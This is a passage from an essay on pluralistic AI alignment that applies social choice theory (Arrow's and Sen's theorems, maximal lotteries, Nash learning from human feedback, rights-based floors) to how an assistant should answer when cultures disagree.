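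| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | A, B and C a third of the time each | Harmful opinions appear as often as people hold them, and someone has to choose the population |

An Overton reply is the same for everyone, so it is a fourth option that the cultures could rank along with A, B and C. It helps only if they like it, and culture 3, which wants machines to stay out of family decisions, might not. Only steerable pluralism gives each culture its own answer.

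This avoids Arrow's theorem because the developer doesn't have to rank every way of assigning answers to cultures. With three cultures and three answers, there are 27 possible assignments. If each culture cares only about its own assistant, no culture can do better than under the assignment that gives A to culture 1, B to culture 2 and C to culture 3. The developer can adopt that assignment without ranking the other 26.

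The simplest way to steer a model is to tell it who the user is. In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead build the steering into the model. They freeze an existing model and add eight adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust its calculations. At each step, a router activates two of the eight based on the text and a description of the user, such as a 55-year-old Buddhist living in Thailand. People with similar profiles tend to share adapters, so training on one group's answers overwrites less of what the model has learned from another group.

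In one test, models had to predict how a person with a given profile had answered questions from the World Values Survey. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7% |
| Original model, prompted to take on the user's profile | 34.9% |
| All parameters trained on all groups together | 45.5% |
| CuMA, with a router that sees only the text | 47.1% |
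| CuMA | 50.6% |
| CuMA, on kinds of profile left out of its training | 48.1% |

Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the models' written answers on a set of controversial topics. GPT-4o chose CuMA's answers over the original model's 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model whose parameters were all trained together.

The results support the method better than the accompanying theory does. Sun and colleagues argue that a single set of parameters must produce a bland average of conflicting values, but their proof assumes a model whose answers cluster around one point. If half of a population answers 1 and half answers 10, such a model does best by centring on 5.5, whereas a language model can give each answer half the time.

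Even the best version was wrong about half the time. Part of the reason may be that people with the same country, religion and age disagree, so a model that answers by profile will give some users answers that fit similar people but not them. CuMA also needs the user's profile, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge may be missing, wrong or private.

Sahoo proposes separate mandates for cultural communities, which would make such differences legally binding on AI systems deployed mainly among a community's members. Courts could check the mandates against fundamental rights, and companies would need permission before releasing a new class of cultural application. Regulators would need to know which community a system serves. If the person with the job offer lives in culture 1 and the parents live in culture 2, either community could claim that its mandate applies to the conversation. Sahoo recognises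 that AI-generated content crosses borders easily, and proposes an international body to coordinate the standards.

### When one culture cares about another's assistant

Separate assistants work well as long as each culture cares only about its own assistant. Sen's liberal paradox, a theorem about individual rights, shows what can go wrong when cultures also care about each other's assistants.

Suppose an assistant could discuss a banned text in culture 1 only (x), in culture 2 only (y) or in neither (z). Culture 1 thinks the text is harmful but trusts its own people more than culture 2's to resist its influence, so it ranks z over x over y. Culture 2 admires the text and thinks culture 1 needs it most, so it ranks x over y over z.

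| Comparison | Reason for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| x against z | They differ only in what happens in culture 1, which prefers z | z over x |
| y against z | They differ only in what happens in culture 2, which prefers y | y over z |
| x against y | Both cultures prefer x | x over y |

The verdicts form a cycle, so every option loses to another. Letting the assistant discuss the text in both cultures doesn't help, because that option loses to y. The two differ only in what happens in culture 1, which would still rather keep the text out of its own assistant.

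Sen proved that no rule can work for every combination of individual rankings, respect Pareto efficiency and give each of at least two voters control over one pair of options. Beyond these conditions, the theorem requires only that the rule always choose something. Because it doesn't require independence or a transitive group ranking, the theorem still applies to a developer who gives up on a common ranking.

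The paradox disappears if neither culture cares what the other's assistant does. Culture 1 then only wants to keep the text out of its own assistant, culture 2 only wants the text in its own, and y suits both. If they do care, the developer could let each culture decide for itself and accept y, although both prefer x. Or the cultures could agree that culture 1 will allow the text and culture 2 will give it up. Both would prefer this to y, but each would have an assistant that goes against its wishes at home, and each would be tempted to break the agreement.

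Letting each culture decide seems the better choice for a text that people can ignore, because a preference about what strangers read is a weak reason to interfere with them. The argument is less convincing when one culture's assistant harms people elsewhere, for instance by helping users harass emigrants from culture 2. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system serves its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also considers everyone else it affects. An assistant tailored to culture 1 may have good direct alignment but poor social alignment.

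Mishra applies Sen's theorem to preference training with an example in which two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One annotator ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated", and that this is inconsistent with Pareto efficiency.

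The example doesn't show a conflict between the two verdicts and the only preference the annotators share, for "complicated" over "fascist". The verdicts reproduce the second annotator's ranking, which includes that preference. More fundamentally, Sen's rights cover matters private to one person, such as the colour of that person's walls, but what a shared model tells everyone about a political party isn't private to any annotator.

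Sen's theorem does apply to private settings, such as whether a person's own assistant will discuss a certain text. Even then, it shows only that rights and Pareto efficiency conflict for some preference profiles, so it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that every model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Mishra's narrowly aligned models for separate groups don't avoid the paradox either, since each culture already has its own assistant in the example of the banned text.

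### Choosing answers by lottery

An assistant that everyone has to share can still vary its answers. The simplest method is to pick a culture at random and give that culture's favourite answer. Theorists call this random dictatorship, although no culture prevails every time. In the majority cycle, this method gives A, B and C a third of the time each, as does the uniform policy of Habib and colleagues. Distributional pluralism has much the same effect when each person would give their own favourite answer.

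Random dictatorship gives every culture a predictable share of the answers, but it ignores everything below first place, so it would never choose a compromise that all three cultures ranked second. An answer that 1% of people love and everyone else finds abhorrent would appear 1% of the time, unless the developer excluded it beforehand. For this reason, Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting distributional pluralism to reasonable answers.

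A maximal lottery uses the full rankings. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define it by comparing two lotteries. We draw one answer from each and count how many more voters prefer the first answer to the second. A lottery is maximal if this margin is, on average, zero or more against every other lottery.

| Voters' rankings | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
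|---|---|---|
| One culture each for ABC, BCA and CAB | A, B and C 33% each | A, B and C 33% each |
| Three cultures for ABC, two for BCA | A 60%, B 40% | A 100% |
| 30% of people for ABC, 45% for BCA, 25% for CAB | A 30%, B 45%, C 25% | A 50%, B 40%, C 10% |

The last row uses the percentages from Mishra's voting example, which form a majority cycle. A beats B by 10 percentage points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 40. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 50%, B gets 40% and C gets 10%. Against an opponent that always answers A, the lottery draws B 40% of the time and loses by 10 points, and draws C 10% of the time and wins by 40, so the gains and losses cancel out. They also cancel out against an opponent that always answers B or always answers C.

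*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms. This doesn't contradict Arrow, because Brandl and Brandt don't require the group's preferences to be transitive. They also restrict how voters compare lotteries. In effect, each voter must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better answer, regardless of how much better it is.

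In one experiment in *Jackpot!*, simulated people had cyclic preferences among three colours. A model trained towards the maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time, while one trained with RLHF always named green.

Lotteries are fair on average, but each person makes the decision about their parents only once. Two people in the same position could get opposite advice, and someone who didn't like the first answer could ask again until the assistant agreed with them. Sorensen and colleagues note that random variation is also unsuitable for behaviour that a developer has to control tightly. Exact duplicates of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can, however close they are to the original.

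### Majority cycles and Nash policies

Nash learning from human feedback aims at a maximal lottery. It trains a model so that no permitted alternative would beat it more than half the time. Its solution is a maximal lottery if there are finitely many answers to a prompt and no penalty for departing from the earlier model. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) works out when Nash learning differs from training on a reward model, assuming that every labeller has a strict ranking and that no pair of answers is tied.

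They first show that a reward model can give the majority's preferred answer the higher score in every pair if and only if there is no majority cycle. A cycle would require an answer to score higher than itself, which is impossible. If there is no cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores that decrease down the ranking work. Only cycles of three answers need checking, because any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves.

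Liu and colleagues show that a Nash policy mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. In their example, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth answer despite the cycle. When no such winner exists, the policy mixes at least three answers.

Liu and colleagues describe this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. It keeps the model from always giving one answer when there is no overall majority winner. But if 51% of people rank the same answer first, a Nash policy always gives that answer, and the other 49% never see their favourite. A minority that wants a guaranteed share of the answers would do better under random dictatorship.

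How often the policy mixes depends on how often a majority winner exists. Liu and colleagues assume that labellers build their rankings independently, from the top down, and are more likely to pick appealing answers first. If no answer is more than a fixed number of times as appealing as another, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 100% as the number of answers grows, and the chance of a majority winner approaches zero. With three labellers, the chance of a majority winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers make a winner about a tenth as likely.

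The surveys of American voters mentioned earlier contained very few cycles, but they compared only three politicians at a time. A language model can write thousands of answers, so some of them are likely to form cycles. Many of these cycles could be between slightly different wordings of the same advice, and those would matter little. The assumption that labellers rank independently also leaves out shared patterns, such as single-peaked preferences, that make cycles rarer.

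### Acting only on what is widely shared

A developer could also accept a partial ordering, a group ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Korinek and Balwit's ideal is an AI system that maximises a measure of the whole society's welfare, but they consider this unattainable and argue that in practice social alignment means following a partial ordering.

In the running example, this would rule out the mocking reply, which all three cultures rank last. It would leave A, B and C unranked, so the developer still wouldn't know which of them to choose.

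Unanimous preferences can't form a cycle, because if every culture prefers x to y and y to z, every culture also prefers x to z. But requiring unanimity gives each culture a veto, so the developer might settle for 90% agreement, which makes cycles possible again. Each culture's own ranking must disagree with at least one preference in any cycle, so the shares of cultures that disagree with each preference must add up to at least 100%. If at most 10% disagree with each one, the cycle needs at least ten options. A language model can easily write ten answers, though few elections have that many serious candidates.

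The same approach works for comparing models. Sorensen and colleagues propose benchmarks that report each goal separately and rank at the top every model that no other model beats on one goal while at least matching it on the rest. This group may be large, and anyone who wants a single winner has to state how they weigh the goals. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) argue similarly that developers should keep conflicting measures of fairness, because each may express a different group's idea of it. They cite a study of 18 datasets that found many models that nearly satisfied several incompatible definitions at once. The study doesn't show that cultures' rankings can be reconciled as easily.

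According to aashishreddy's student essay *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Korinek and Balwit would have AI systems fall back on fundamental rights where society really does disagree. A right to make one's own decisions would stop the assistant from lying about the parents' health to keep the person at home. It wouldn't settle whether the assistant should give honest advice to move or to stay, or no advice at all.

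The essay raises Sen's theorem as an objection, and the example of the banned text supports it. The cultures agree on x over y, so the shared ordering includes that comparison. They disagree about the other two pairs, so rights decide them, putting z over x and y over z. Using rights to fill the gaps therefore produces the cycle again, with x over y, y over z and z over x.

To escape it, the developer has to decide whether unanimous preferences or rights come first. If unanimous preferences come first, they eliminate y. Culture 1's right then selects z over x, and culture 2 loses control of its own assistant. If rights come first, they eliminate x and z, leaving y even though both cultures prefer x. Rights protect people more reliably in the second version, where they limit what shared preferences can decide instead of applying only to the choices those preferences leave open.

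### Fair principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel starts from limits like these instead of from preferences. He argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else, and that building it into AI would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He concludes that the task is to find principles for AI that people with different beliefs can all regard as fair.

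Gabriel doesn't think each society's own principles are enough. Some societies support practices that harm people, groups with different moral views come into conflict, and a global technology is hard to divide along national lines. He looks for principles with worldwide support and considers human rights a promising candidate. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, so people can endorse the same right for different reasons. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things. A developer would learn more about what an AI system should do from rights to goods and services, but fewer people agree on those.

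Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel discusses a review that found 84 documents on AI ethics converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. The documents differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written more of the documents than any other kind of organisation, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented.

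Another approach is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. The philosopher John Rawls called this the veil of ignorance. People behind it don't know whether they belong to culture 1 or 2, or whether they are the child with the job offer or an ageing parent, so they can't favour their own position and there are no conflicting rankings to combine. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

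The veil removes disagreement between cultures, but the result still depends on how people behind it choose under uncertainty, which is disputed. In the earlier example, one culture valued A at 10 and B at 1, the other valued A at 1 and B at 10, and both valued a balanced answer at 4. A person with an even chance of belonging to either culture can expect an average of 5.5 from A or B and only 4 from the balanced answer. John Harsanyi, who used a similar thought experiment, would have had them maximise this average. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic principles of their society would guard against the worst outcome, reasoning that favours the balanced answer here.

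### A floor under disagreement

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject aggregated preferences as a target. They argue that people want accurate and honest AI in general, but in the moment reward answers that flatter them or confirm what they already believe. Some widely held values are also harmful. Kazeev and Phan cite estimates that around 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary.

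One proposal is a floor that no culture's preferences can override. The system should aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within three constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The constraints hold even when breaking them would serve the aim, so an assistant may not exaggerate a medicine's benefits even if doing so would persuade more patients to take it. If it can't help within the constraints, it can refuse.

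Kazeev and Phan say that above the floor, an assistant should adapt its language and manners to the user, and also its advice where neither side of a disagreement is simply mistaken. They give reliance on family in old age as an example, and say that career advice which assumes individualist values is incompetent when the user doesn't hold them. The message about the job abroad therefore falls above the floor, which rules out lying to the person but leaves A, B and C open. For such questions, Kazeev and Phan recommend Overton pluralism, which culture 3 may still dislike.

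Critics could reply that the floor is a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that they defend it from within a tradition, but answer that each part can be tested without relying on people's preferences: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by whether the system's statements match its own estimates, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

This answer works well for accuracy and honesty but only partly for competence, because someone has to decide which results count. Advice to move might raise the person's income but leave the parents lonely. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal decide and treat disputes about goals as legitimate differences, so the hardest cases still depend on each culture's values.

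Lawfulness fits least well with their own examples. They want to stop AI from endorsing physical punishment and the rejection of gay people where these views are common. Yet by their figures, corporal punishment in the home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. An assistant could describe such laws accurately, apply them predictably and still support them. Facts about the harm to children are relevant, but they count against physical punishment only for someone who already believes that parents shouldn't harm their children. To exclude these views reliably, the floor would need something like Gabriel's human rights, which have moral content that accuracy and lawfulness lack.

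### Whether principles bring the problem back

Somebody has to choose the principles, and people disagree about those too. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution for an AI model is itself the product of combining people's preferences, and that someone still has to use judgement when its principles conflict.

As a point of logic, this is correct. If the three cultures rank three possible constitutions and may rank them in any way, Arrow's theorem applies to constitutions exactly as it does to answers. But several things can make the choice of principles easier:

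- People may agree more about principles than about cases. All three cultures might accept that an assistant shouldn't lie, even though they disagree about what it should say to someone with a job offer abroad.
- The cultures don't have to rank the constitutions. If each one only lists those it could live with, the developer can choose the one that most cultures accept, and no cycle can arise.
- A developer chooses a constitution rarely, so Ian Little's objection to demanding consistency across profiles has more force here than it does for everyday answers.

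A developer may also hold that some principles don't depend on a vote. If deceiving users is wrong, it doesn't become acceptable because two cultures out of three prefer it. The developer then has no preferences to aggregate but must defend the principle to people who reject it, and Gabriel's worry about imposing values applies fully. The defence has to be stronger the more the principle burdens those people. A rule that the assistant must always put ambition before family would need a much stronger defence than a ban on lying, which burdens them little.

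The problem returns most clearly when a developer applies principles that everyone has accepted. Suppose all three cultures agree that the assistant should respect the user's freedom to decide and show concern for the user's family. Culture 1 could read this as a reason to encourage the move, culture 2 as a reason to mention the parents' needs and urge the user to stay, and culture 3 as a reason to keep quiet. The developer can write a more detailed rule to settle the matter, but the cultures are likely to rank the possible rules the same way they rank the answers.
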